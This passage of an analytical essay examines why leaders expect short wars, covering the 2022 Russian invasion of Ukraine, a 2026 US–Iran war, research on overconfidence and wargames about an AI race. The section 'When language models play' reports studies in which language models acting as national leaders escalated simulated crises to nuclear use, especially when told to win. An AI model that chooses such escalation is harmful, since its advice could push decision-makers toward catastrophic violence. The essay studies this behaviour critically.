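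Much of the older account still holds. Stein's planners disagreed about how long the war would last, but all of them wanted a powerful offensive. Jagow's letter is still good evidence that German leaders worried about how strong Russia would be in 1917, even if Lieber is right that they did not attack out of fear of a Russian attack in August 1914. But Lieber's claim that they did not misjudge modern war is hard to reconcile with a ministry's refusal to stockpile for one. It seems that some officials firmly believed in a quick victory and that Moltke desperately hoped for one.

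German leaders had expected Russia to become too strong for them in 1917, but that year it collapsed in revolution. Nobody can say whether their forecast was right, because the war changed the outcome.

### Kyiv in ten days

Russia's leaders planned to overrun Ukraine in ten days and be ready to annex it by August 2022, according to a report by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi and three colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They relied on surprise, missile strikes and airborne troops who would seize an airport near Kyiv, and they expected the Ukrainian government to flee or fall. They achieved much of the surprise they wanted. Because Ukraine had kept many of its best troops in the east, the attackers outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by about twelve to one.

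On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Russian state news agency published and then withdrew an article celebrating victory. Five weeks later the Russian army was retreating from Kyiv. Three years after the invasion, Russia held only about a fifth of the country.

Secrecy undid much of the advantage it gave the Russians. Many soldiers learned only hours beforehand that they were going to war, so they drove south in long columns, unprepared to fight their way in. Their commanders also had no alternative plan for when the Ukrainians resisted. Companies and governments that hide an AI project face a similar problem, because the people who would have to use the system can't train with it until they know it exists.

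Americans made much the same error, so advisers' fear of a dictator probably doesn't fully explain it. US intelligence correctly predicted the invasion, but General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Analysts could count Russian battalions in satellite images, but had no comparable way to measure how hard Ukrainians would fight.

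### Iran in four to five weeks

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump told *The New York Times* that he intended the strikes to continue for "four to five weeks", according to *Wait, I Thought We Won the War Already?* (2026). In Channel 4 News' *Trump’s Iran war gamble explained* (2026), Rosemary Kelanic, an analyst at the research group Defense Priorities, says she thinks Trump expected a new regime within three days, partly because of his rapid success in Venezuela shortly before.

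The attackers relied on air power, precision weapons and good intelligence about where Iran's leaders were, all of which worked. By 3 April the United States had carried out more than 12,000 strikes. The Pentagon reported that it had destroyed over two thirds of Iran's ballistic missile launchers, and Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90%. But The American Conservative's *A First Pass at Scoring the Iran War* (2026) points out that Iran might have been saving its missiles for a long war. It needed only a few dozen a day to upset energy markets. One strike on a gas plant in Qatar stopped 17% of the country's production and did $20 billion of damage.

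Iran's most effective response was to close the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries around a quarter of the world's oil. Kelanic says that American intelligence professionals knew this might happen and that the administration appears to have rejected their assessments.

Two ceasefires failed to hold, and in early December, forty weeks after the first strikes, the war still had no settlement. Khamenei's son had succeeded him. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings estimated in September that the strikes had removed at most half of Iran's missile capability, some of which Iran had probably rebuilt. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, found in June that the United States had achieved none of its stated goals, and Chapman (2026), in *Trump's Iran War Has Succeeded on No Stated Count*, reached the same conclusion at the end of August. Both are critics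 of the war. Its defenders can fairly reply that Iran lost much of its navy, its air force and its senior leadership. The Iranian government may yet make concessions it would have refused before the war, but Trump's timetable was too short by a factor of at least eight.

The long war also weakened the United States against a stronger rival. By late April, the United States had fired about 1,100 stealth cruise missiles built for a war with China, close to the number it had left. It had also fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk missiles, about ten times what it buys in a year.

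### Quick victories and the usual length of a war

These three wars are a biased sample, because anyone who looks for disappointed expectations will find some. Other wars really were short:

| War | Length of the fighting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia and Austria, 1866 | Seven weeks | Austria gave up its role in German affairs |
| Prussia and France, 1870–71 | Six months | Germany united and took Alsace and part of Lorraine |
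| Germany and France, 1940 | Six weeks | France signed an armistice, but Britain fought on |
| Israel and its neighbours, 1967 | Six days | Israel tripled the territory it held; Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973 |
| American-led coalition and Iraq, 1991 | Six weeks | Iraq left Kuwait; Saddam Hussein stayed in power |

Even the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 lasted longer than its reputation suggests. Prussia and its allies captured the French emperor and an entire army after six weeks, but a new republican government in Paris fought on for almost five months.

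In most of these wars, the winner demanded something that the loser's government could concede and still survive. Bismarck kept his terms for Austria mild, and the coalition of 1991 wanted to force Iraq out of Kuwait, not to overthrow its government. In France in 1940, a new government that wanted to stop fighting came to power. Ukraine's leaders in 2022 and Iran's in 2026 had much less reason to stop, because their attackers wanted to remove them.

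Most wars between states are fairly short, as the political scientist Alex Weisiger stresses in *Logics of War* (2013). Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, measured the length of wars between states since 1946 using data from Uppsala University. About 26% ended within a month and another 25% within a year. The rest lasted over a decade on average, often as occasional clashes. A leader who expects a war to end within a year is therefore right about half the time. But once a war has lasted a month, the chance that it will end within the year falls to about a third (25% out of the remaining 74%).

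Attackers also win more often than they lose. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam counted victories and defeats since 1816 and left out draws. Dictatorships won about 60% of the wars they started and 34% of those in which they were attacked. The corresponding figures for democracies were 93% and 63%. The 93% is based on few cases, and Alexander Downes found that the democratic advantage largely disappears when draws are included and states that joined a war later are separated from those that started it.

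These percentages partly reflect that governments choose which wars to start. A state that attacks only when its chances are good should win more than half the time, and its record is a poor guide to how it would have done in the wars it decided against. Deciding which side counts as the attacker is also a problem. France declared war in 1870, so a data set that goes by declarations records a failed French attack, although Mitchell finds the historian Josef Becker convincing when he argues that Bismarck deliberately provoked the war.

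A 60% success rate would show overconfidence only if leaders typically put their chances above 60%, and very few of them wrote down a probability. The record gives a starting point for judging an AI lead. A quick victory is quite possible, but a leader who is 90% sure of one needs a reason to think this war will differ from most others.

### Better weapons and better use of them

Stephen Biddle's *Military Power*, a 2004 study of land warfare, casts doubt on whether superior technology is a good reason to expect a short war. Biddle argues that firepower had become so lethal by 1914 that large numbers of soldiers could no longer survive moving in the open. In his view, success since then has depended mainly on "force employment", the doctrine and tactics with which armies use their equipment. The best approach, the "modern system", relies on cover, dispersion, suppressing fire and small units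 that can act independently. Defenders also need depth and reserves.

The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* describes how Biddle tested the theory on three cases that seem to favour rival explanations. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines on the Somme after years of deadlock, though their weapons were much like the British ones. In July 1944 the British attacked in Normandy with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but failed to break through a deep defence. The third case is the one-sided Gulf War of 1991.

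Biddle argues that technology mattered in 1991 because it let the US-led coalition exploit Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions and a failure to post lookouts. When he corrected those mistakes in a computer simulation of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply even though the Americans kept all their technology. This weakens Aschenbrenner's use of the Gulf War as evidence of what a lead of 20 to 30 years can do, because the same lead might have achieved much less against a more skilful army.

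Biddle also found that standard measures of national resources predict the winner of a war only slightly more often than a coin toss. A 2005 review of *Military Power* summarises the book's conclusion more cautiously, as giving force employment as big a role as numbers and technology. That version seems safer, since skill is hard to measure and historians can be tempted to find it on whichever side won. Russia's attack on Kyiv fits Biddle's theory well, because the attackers had the numbers and modern equipment but moved in exposed columns along a few roads.

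Biddle studied land battles fought by people, so his theory is of little use for judging cyberattacks or the bombing of Iran. AI could also improve force employment, the skill that Biddle treats as separate from technology, by helping a poorly trained army plan operations, coordinate its units and avoid the mistakes that the Iraqis made. Until an army shows that it can use AI this way, better AI alone is a weak reason to expect a short war.

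### When both sides expect to win

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength and end when they agree. He noticed that leaders on both sides often started out expecting to do well. This is called mutual optimism, and at least one side must be wrong. A few battles can then reveal the countries' relative strength, which both sides refused to accept beforehand.

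Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay think that rational leaders should not need to fight battles to learn that their estimates are too optimistic. In Fearon's example of the Russo-Japanese War, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to nearly 150%. When the Russians saw that Japan was willing to fight, they should have taken this as evidence that the Japanese knew something they didn't and that Japan was stronger than it looked. Each side should keep revising its estimate in this way until at least one prefers a settlement.

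Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, prove that mutual optimism cannot lead rational states to war under three conditions. Both sides must know that war is wasteful, war must happen only if both prefer it to a settlement, and it must be plain to everyone on the eve of the war that both are about to fight.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar reply that the argument leaves out how beliefs lead to war in a real crisis. One mechanism they offer is a trade-off between risk and return. Suppose a large state and a small one dispute a region worth 1, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The large state would win 80% of the time if the small one is weak, but only 40% if it is strong. The small state knows whether it is weak or strong, while the large state thinks there is a 70% chance that the small one is weak.

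A weak small state would accept 0.1 of the region, and a strong one would insist on 0.5. If the large state offers 0.5, it avoids war and keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 when the small state is weak and has to fight a war worth 0.3 when it is strong. The small state has a 70% chance of being weak, so the low offer brings an average of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. The large state therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 30% risk of war. When the small state is strong, the large one puts its own chance of winning at 68% and the small one correctly puts its own at 60%, so together they are too optimistic even though neither has been irrational.

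If the large state were expected to raise its offer after a refusal, a weak state would refuse too, to look strong. A strong state therefore has to show its strength by doing something that a weak one would find too expensive or dangerous, such as mobilising its army. Slantchev and Tarar call this costly signalling, and it can itself cause the war.

*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, a version of the same reply, accepts that the proof is correct but says that two of its assumptions are implausible. If either is relaxed, enough optimism can cause a war. Part of the difficulty is that a state doesn't need its enemy's agreement to attack. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) went on to study models in which either side can start the war alone, and found that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

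In the example, the two sides' estimates can add up to more than 100% whether or not they fight. If the large state sees a 30% chance that the small one is weak, the low offer brings it 0.48 on average, so it offers 0.5 instead and there is peace, even though the estimates add up to 112% when the small state is strong. At 40%, the low offer brings 0.54, so the large state makes it, and a strong small state fights. Their estimates then add up to 116%, but after the costs of war they expect only 0.96 between them. Both would have preferred a split of 0.48 for the large state and 0.52 for the small one. Optimism makes war more likely in this example, but so does a state's willingness to gamble.

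Slantchev and Tarar make the stronger argument about real crises, but Fey and Ramsay's point is still good advice. A leader who expects to win easily should ask why the rival isn't backing down. Experiments on overconfidence give some reason to doubt that leaders often do this.

AI could make mutual optimism harder to correct. A state can parade its tanks without making them less useful, but if it demonstrates a secret cyberattack, its rival learns what to repair. Both sides may therefore hide their best systems, and each may assume that its own are better.

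Weisiger finds that preventive wars, in which a state fights because it fears its rival's future growth, tend to be longer and deadlier, because the declining state wants to cripple its rival and not just win a better bargain. In Weisiger's explanation, the first battles of a war help settle a disagreement about who is stronger, but they do nothing to make a growing rival's promises believable. Most wars are short, but a war to stop a rival from getting decisive AI would be preventive, and so more likely to be long.

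### Where the judgement goes wrong

| War | Own military capability | The enemy's resistance | What success in battle would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Too optimistic about a quick defeat of France, though Moltke had doubts | Some leaders hoped Belgium would yield and Britain stay out | The War Ministry expected early defeats to make an enemy give up |
| Russia, 2022 | Badly overrated | Badly underrated | Russia did not win the battle for Kyiv, so the belief went untested |
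| United States, 2026 | Largely right about air strikes | Underrated, above all at Hormuz | Killing Iran's leaders did not bring down the regime |

The attackers most consistently misjudged resistance. They did so with very different amounts of technical superiority, and in 2026 a nearly accurate view of American air power did not prevent the mistake. Most measurements of an AI lead concern the first column, so a leader could have perfectly accurate measurements and still be wrong about the other two.

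Early success can hide the mistake of expecting a short war for years. Chapman recalls that even the Vietnam War looked winnable six months after US Marines landed at Da Nang, and that the Taliban were shattered six months after the invasion of Afghanistan. The Taliban returned to power after twenty years. On 1 April 2026 Trump told Americans that Iran's navy was gone and its air force in ruins, but the regime needed neither to stay in power or to close the Strait of Hormuz.

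More information might not have helped. American officials had been warned about Hormuz, and Moltke's doubts about a short war did not persuade the War Ministry to stockpile supplies. Before relying on an AI lead to win quickly, a leader could ask advisers who on the other side would order the fighting to stop, and why that person would be better off giving the order. In Kyiv and Tehran, the attackers were trying to remove the people who could have given it.

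## Experiments, surveys and games on overconfidence

Historians can show that a leader misjudged a war, but they rarely know what odds the leader gave beforehand, and they can't rerun the war with a less confident leader. Van Evera, quoted by the Singapore international studies school RSIS (2023), concluded that some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740. But leaders may have been just as optimistic in crises that ended peacefully. Experimenters can ask every participant for a forecast first, then compare those who attacked with those who didn't.

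### Fighting over diamonds

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues had about 200 people play a computer game in pairs. Each player led an imaginary country in a dispute with the other player's country over newly discovered diamonds near their border. Players could negotiate, build up their armed forces, do nothing or attack.

Before the game, the players predicted where they would rank among the 200, with 1 the best. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100, but on average the players placed themselves well above the middle. Players who later launched unprovoked attacks had predicted better ranks for themselves than those who did not. The players with the highest expectations tended to get the worst results. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

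A player who predicts 60th place is claiming to be better than about 70% of the field. If two such players meet, their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to about 140%, much like those of Russia and Japan before their war.

Johnson and colleagues measured players' confidence but did not change it, so the experiment can't show that confidence caused the attacks. Competitive players may both rate themselves highly and enjoy attacking. The players also knew little about their opponents and had almost nothing to lose. Their error was overplacement, which means ranking themselves too high relative to others. Moore and Healy found overplacement on easy tasks but not on hard ones, and turning an AI lead into power is hard, so leaders may not make the same error.

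### What officials are sure of

Overprecision, or too much certainty, is a better-documented problem among people who do this work for a living. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four institutions that used the survey in their teaching, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. In most classes, more than 90% of students took part.

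Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Using words instead of numbers hardly helped, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Their forecasts were worse than their judgements about current facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

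Friedman scored the officials by the squared difference between each estimate and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower scores are better. If the statements given a 90% chance are true 57% of the time, those answers score 0.35 on average, while answers of 57% would score about 0.25. The average official scored 0.280. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that.

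The officials generally gave higher probabilities to statements that were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of their knowledge. About 96% of them would have done better if they had been less certain about every answer.

Overconfidence compounds when a judgement depends on several estimates. A leader who is 90% sure of each of the five estimates behind a decisive lead, and treats them as independent, would put the chance that all five are right at 59%. If each estimate is right only 57% of the time, the true chance is about 6%. These figures illustrate the effect and are not forecasts.

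People answer surveys quickly, and a survey can exaggerate overconfidence if its questions are unusually tricky. More careful judgements are sometimes too cautious. Friedman cites a study that found this in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, and another of 199 American intelligence judgements on the spread of nuclear weapons, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. A government with good procedures may therefore do much better than its officials would alone. Friedman replies that leaders often act on intuition anyway, and that officials in the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq. Trump's "at least a year" and Sullivan's "six months or so" sound more like survey answers than intelligence estimates, though both men may have had such estimates in mind.

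Officials also found it easier to believe a statement than to doubt it. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%, but across 280 pairs they added up to 110%.

A president could give advisers the same test. Half would estimate the chance that the United States will still be ahead in two years, and the other half the chance that China will have caught up by then. If the two averages add up to much more than 100%, the wording of the question is affecting the estimates. The same bias could lead one group of officials to overrate their country's lead and another to overrate the danger from a rival, depending on what each was asked.

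### Two minutes of training

Before they answered, Friedman gave a random subset of the officials a briefing that took about two minutes to read. It showed how overconfident earlier groups had been and explained that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. Officials who read it scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who did not, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution.

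That is a good result for a two-minute briefing, but 0.274 is still worse than the 0.250 that someone who claims to know nothing would get. The officials also took the survey right after the briefing, so the effect may fade before they next make a serious decision.

Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat the chance as closer to 60% than 90%, and those who think it unlikely to treat it as closer to 40% than 10%. This is sensible for questions like those in the survey, but it would be a bad rule for rare events. NATO officials' overconfidence about defence budgets is no reason to raise an estimate of the risk of nuclear war from 1% to 40%.

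### Feeling able, in control and safe

*Fortune Favours the Bold* lists three tendencies that psychologists call "positive illusions": exaggerating one's abilities, exaggerating one's control over events and feeling invulnerable to risk. Most healthy people have them to some degree.

A government is probably most likely to overestimate its abilities when it judges how well it could turn a lead in AI into military or economic power. It can compare models on public tests, but it has never run a war or an economy with AGI. It also knows its own plans better than its rival's, so it can easily picture its own succeeding.

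Ellen Langer demonstrated the illusion of control with lottery tickets in a 1975 paper. Office workers bought tickets for a dollar, and some chose their own while others received one at random. When Langer asked what price they would sell at, those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although choosing did not improve their chances of winning.

Unlike lottery players, officials who design chip controls have some influence over the outcome. But they may still give their policy too much credit for the lead in AI, and so expect tighter controls to lengthen it. The lead also depends on smugglers, on what researchers in Beijing discover and on when companies happen to release their models. Officials could test their judgment by writing down how they expect a new restriction to change the lead, then comparing this with what happened a year later.

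Feeling invulnerable lowers the losses a leader expects. An American or Chinese leader may accept that someone could lose control of a powerful AI, but assume that only the other side would be careless enough to do so. If both leaders think this way, each may see racing as the safer choice.

### After the decision

Johnson and Tierney's *The Rubicon Theory of War* explains why governments spend so much of peacetime afraid of each other, even though people tend to be optimistic. It uses a psychological model of decision-making in which people compare their options fairly impartially before they choose. Afterwards, they concentrate on carrying out their choice and become more prone to biases such as overconfidence. The theory is named after the river that Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, when he committed himself to civil war.

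On this account, some of the optimism that historians find on the eve of a war is a result of the decision to fight, so it can't have caused that decision. It can still do harm, because an optimistic leader may turn down a last offer, choose a riskier plan or see no need to stockpile supplies.

The theory suggests that a government should record its estimate of what a lead is worth before it decides to race, and revisit the estimate later. This is hard in AI because there may be no clear moment of decision. Companies have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars, and many of the people who now advise governments about the lead committed themselves to the race years ago. Someone who hasn't done so would be a better judge, but probably knows less about the technology.

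### Do biases favour hawks?

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, and Jonathan Renshon argued in *Why Hawks Win* (2007) that human psychology gives an unfair advantage to hawks, who are more willing to use force than to negotiate. They had listed the biases that psychologists had found over forty years, and were startled that all of them favoured hawks.

Kahneman and Renshon describe a choice between losing $890 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. Most people take the gamble, even though it loses $900 on average. A leader who sees falling behind in AI as a certain loss may likewise gamble on sabotage or a reckless sprint. Kahneman and Renshon also describe an experiment in which Israeli Jews thought less of a real Israeli peace plan when told that Palestinians had written it. American officials may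 similarly distrust a proposal to slow AI development because it came from Beijing, and Chinese officials may distrust one because it came from Washington.

The same biases can also mislead doves. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler in September 1938 and wrote privately that Hitler seemed to be a man who could be relied on once he had given his word. Chamberlain negotiated because he was overconfident about his judgement and his power to control events. Kahneman and Renshon accept that British doves were wrong before the Second World War, but they treat this as a case in which the hawks happened to be right. Chamberlain's mistake is also evidence against the claim that the biases all favour hawks. A leader who exaggerates their control over events might just as easily sign an AI treaty that nobody can verify.

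The overall effect of these biases depends on how strong each one is and when it operates, so listing more of them doesn't show which way they push on balance. Kahneman and Renshon are more convincing about particular mechanisms than about the overall effect. For example, distrust of a rival's proposals makes agreement harder to reach, whoever is right about the technology.

### When overconfidence pays

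Johnson, whose wargame linked overconfidence to aggression, later argued that biases can also help. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, which he co-wrote, describes a computer model in which states with different levels of confidence compete for territory and resources. Overconfident states came to predominate. They attacked more often and gained resources when they won. They were also more likely to gang up on a weak state, which then had to divide its defences. When states attacked only if they believed they were overwhelmingly stronger, those with accurate beliefs passed up many wars they would probably have won.

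The last result depends on states using a crude rule to decide when to attack. If a state waits for overwhelming superiority when a modest advantage would be enough, overestimating its strength corrects for its excessive caution. A state that weighed the gains and losses properly would not need to overestimate its strength.

In a simpler model that Johnson and James Fowler published in 2011, two rivals each decide whether to claim a prize. If only one claims it, that rival gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both suffer damage and the stronger one wins the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the other side has a 50% chance of staying out, and a claimant would win a fight 30% of the time. If a fight does 0.2 of damage to each side, claiming the prize is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.55 on average. A rival that stays out because it expects to lose a fight gets nothing, so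 an overconfident rival that claims the prize does better on average. If the damage is 3, claiming the prize is worth −0.85 on average, and staying out is better.

Overconfidence may therefore be more useful to a company than to a nuclear power. A company that overrates itself can lose its investors' money, but it may win a market that more realistic competitors stayed out of.

Johnson's book *Strategic Instincts* (2020) makes the case from history, arguing, for instance, that George Washington's confidence helped the American colonists keep fighting a much stronger Britain. That may be true, but people who study famous victories will find many overconfident leaders who won. To judge whether overconfidence helps, they would also need to count the forgotten rebels who were just as confident and lost, as Golder and Tellis counted pioneering companies that failed.

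### The strategist's curse

A leader can also become too optimistic without any of these biases. Dan Altman described how in *The Strategist's Curse* (2015), using an idea from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the one that overestimates it most tends to win and pay too much. A leader who chooses the most promising of several plans has a similar problem, because that plan may look best either because it is good or because its chances were overestimated the most.

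Suppose a leader compares ten plans for exploiting an AI lead, each with a true 50% chance of success. The advisers' estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two thirds fall between 35% and 65%. The highest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 23 points, above the truth. The best-looking plan therefore seems to have about a 73% chance of success, although it is no better than the others.

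| Plans compared | Best-looking plan, if estimates err by 5 points | If they err by 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 53% | 58% |
| 5 | 56% | 67% |
| 10 | 58% | 73% |
| 20 | 59% | 78% |

The leader in this example isn't vain and has honest advisers. The errors in the estimates come from uncertainty, and choosing the highest estimate favors errors that make a plan look too good. If the leader would act only on an estimated chance of at least 70%, the estimate for a single plan would reach that level by luck about 9% of the time. With ten plans, at least one estimate would reach it about 62% of the time.

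Real plans differ in quality, so choosing among them helps somewhat. If their true chances of success also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points around 50%, the best-looking of ten plans will appear to have a 78% chance when its true chance is about 59%. The leader has picked a better plan than average but overestimates its chance by about 19 points. If the advisers share some of the same errors, choosing the best-looking plan inflates the estimate less, but the shared errors remain.

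AI could make the curse worse. If a planning system easily produced a thousand options but estimated their chances with the same errors, at least one would almost always look nearly certain to work. Better estimates would help more than extra options, as the middle column shows.

The remedy is to have a second team assess only the chosen plan, without seeing the first estimate. The second estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because it played no part in choosing the plan. In the original example, it would average 50%. The two teams need independent sources, since the second team will repeat many of the first team's mistakes if it uses the same intelligence and the same AI model.

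### Playing out an AI race

None of this research involves AGI, which nobody has had to use in a war or a crisis, but games let people act out such a situation. The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

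Two of the four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team takes up to two policy actions that it invents and decides what AI research to do. It can keep its actions and its research secret. All the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen, and then a facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. The teams also build up military, cyber and diplomatic power. Their research leads towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that develops it rolls dice to find out whether its AI is safe.

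In "quite a few games", the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it from getting this AI. Many of the attacks were cyber operations, but some games ended in conventional war and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the games has made them much more worried about such a war. They think a follower without any guarantee of its independence attacks because it sees the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. Patell and Guest want to reduce this fear with promises of restraint, and the facilitators likewise came to see an agreement protecting each side's autonomy as critical. But in the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, they often cheated.

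Stealing AI models or research secrets was one of the most common actions, and teams sometimes discovered very late that a theft had wiped out their lead. In a few games, a team gained a decisive strategic advantage through cyber power before anyone reached the most advanced AI. More often, several teams reached the most advanced AI on the last turn. No team chose to delay deploying it over safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game and many players worked on AI safety.

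The game's rules help produce some of these results. Each turn covers two years, so teams six months apart can finish at the same time, and the game can't show what a six-month lead is worth. Players who know it is the last turn also have no reason to protect their reputation. And the game sets conditions for winning, which encourages players to treat AI as a contest.

The larger problem is that the findings rest on the impressions of three facilitators, who helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and helped write the paper. They completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. "Quite a few" could mean eight games or twenty. Many players were already interested in AI risk, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to take that risk very seriously.

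A session in Paris shows how much the game depends on its moderator. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers playing it. After an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The moderator's judgement may be reasonable, but anything the players did next depended on it. The games are good at revealing moves that a planner had not thought of, but they can't show how likely those moves are.

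### Testing what players believe

RAND has developed several games about AGI. Tsunami explores how national leaders might decide what to do as AGI is developed and used (RAND, *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, 2025). *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants respond to an AI crisis in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor.

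Breakwater, a newer RAND game, comes closest to addressing how belief in a decisive lead affects behaviour. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game is meant to help show when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, how their beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the results of early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

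A game like this could test Burdette and Demelash's argument that belief in a lasting first-mover advantage makes an attack more likely. The organisers would tell half the teams that experts expect the first country to stay ahead, tell the other half that experts expect rivals to catch up within a year, and keep everything else the same. If the first group attacked much more often over many games, the facilitators' own views would be an unlikely explanation, provided the facilitators did not know what each team had been told.

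### When language models play

Running enough games with people is expensive, so some researchers use AI models as players. They can run many more games on the same budget, but they have to ask whether the models behave like leaders at all.

Kenneth Payne's simulated crises between nuclear powers ended in the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons 95% of the time. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected something similar when they had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In the first version, the two sides avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

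Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have suggested that models escalate because they learned from texts with much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson suggest that the goals of the game matter more, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Unlike the players in Payne's game, theirs started without set goals and could invent their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

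A few runs can still be informative. If a model used nuclear weapons 95% of the time, the chance of three peaceful runs in a row would be only 1 in 8,000, so some difference between the two set-ups probably affected the results. But three peaceful runs are also consistent with a true rate of nuclear use as high as about 60%, so they are poor evidence that a model is safe.

These games are weak evidence of how a president would act, because a language model would lose nothing in a war. They are more useful as a warning about advice from AI systems. A government that asks an AI system how to win the AI race may get a more aggressive plan than one that asks how to respond to a rival's progress. Officials could ask both questions many times and compare the answers before showing a leader any plan.

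### From players to presidents

Friedman's survey shows that rank and experience protect less against overconfidence than one might hope. Friedman gave it to officials in a class at the US National War College, and 775 people recruited online who took the same survey were about as overconfident. Participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that recruited from the public, did better than the officials. When they gave an outcome a 95% chance, it happened about 85% of the time. So ordinary people are probably reasonable stand-ins for officials in studies of overprecision, though the survey included no officials from China and nobody has given it to heads of government.

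The evidence on company chiefs comes mostly from finance. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey used ten years of surveys in which senior finance executives predicted the return on the American stock market. The executives gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result, but only 36% of the ranges did. Companies with more overconfident executives invested and borrowed more. Predicting the stock market is very different from predicting AI, and executives at AI companies know far more about their subject. But the officials also knew a good deal about defence and were still overconfident.

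AI company chiefs may also be unusually optimistic because of how they got the job. Of all the people who might have founded an AI company ten years ago, those who thought AI would be most valuable were the most likely to do it. This is the strategist's curse applied to people, and it would happen even if the whole group's estimates were right on average. But some of the founders were right about AI when almost everyone else was wrong, so their optimism doesn't prove them wrong.

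Leaders could be more or less cautious than players. A president has intelligence agencies, legal advisers and generals who can object to a plan, and would have to live with the consequences of starting a war. League and Dawson note that games give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not, so a government would probably be less ready to fight than the players who launched attacks in Intelligence Rising. But advisers who share a leader's views can make the leader more extreme, and a leader may have staked their career on winning an AI race, which few players have done.

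Experience would correct some of these errors if leaders got quick and clear feedback. Friedman cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts take full credit for good judgements and explain away bad ones. A company can find out within months whether its next model performed as well as it predicted, but there is no series of decisive AI leads to learn from. A leader could still track how accurately advisers forecast smaller questions. Advisers might write down the chance that a Chinese model will reach Fable 5.2's score on the Artificial Analysis index by June 2027, or that an army unit will be using a new AI system by its deadline. After fifty such forecasts, the leader would know how often the events each adviser called 90% likely had happened.
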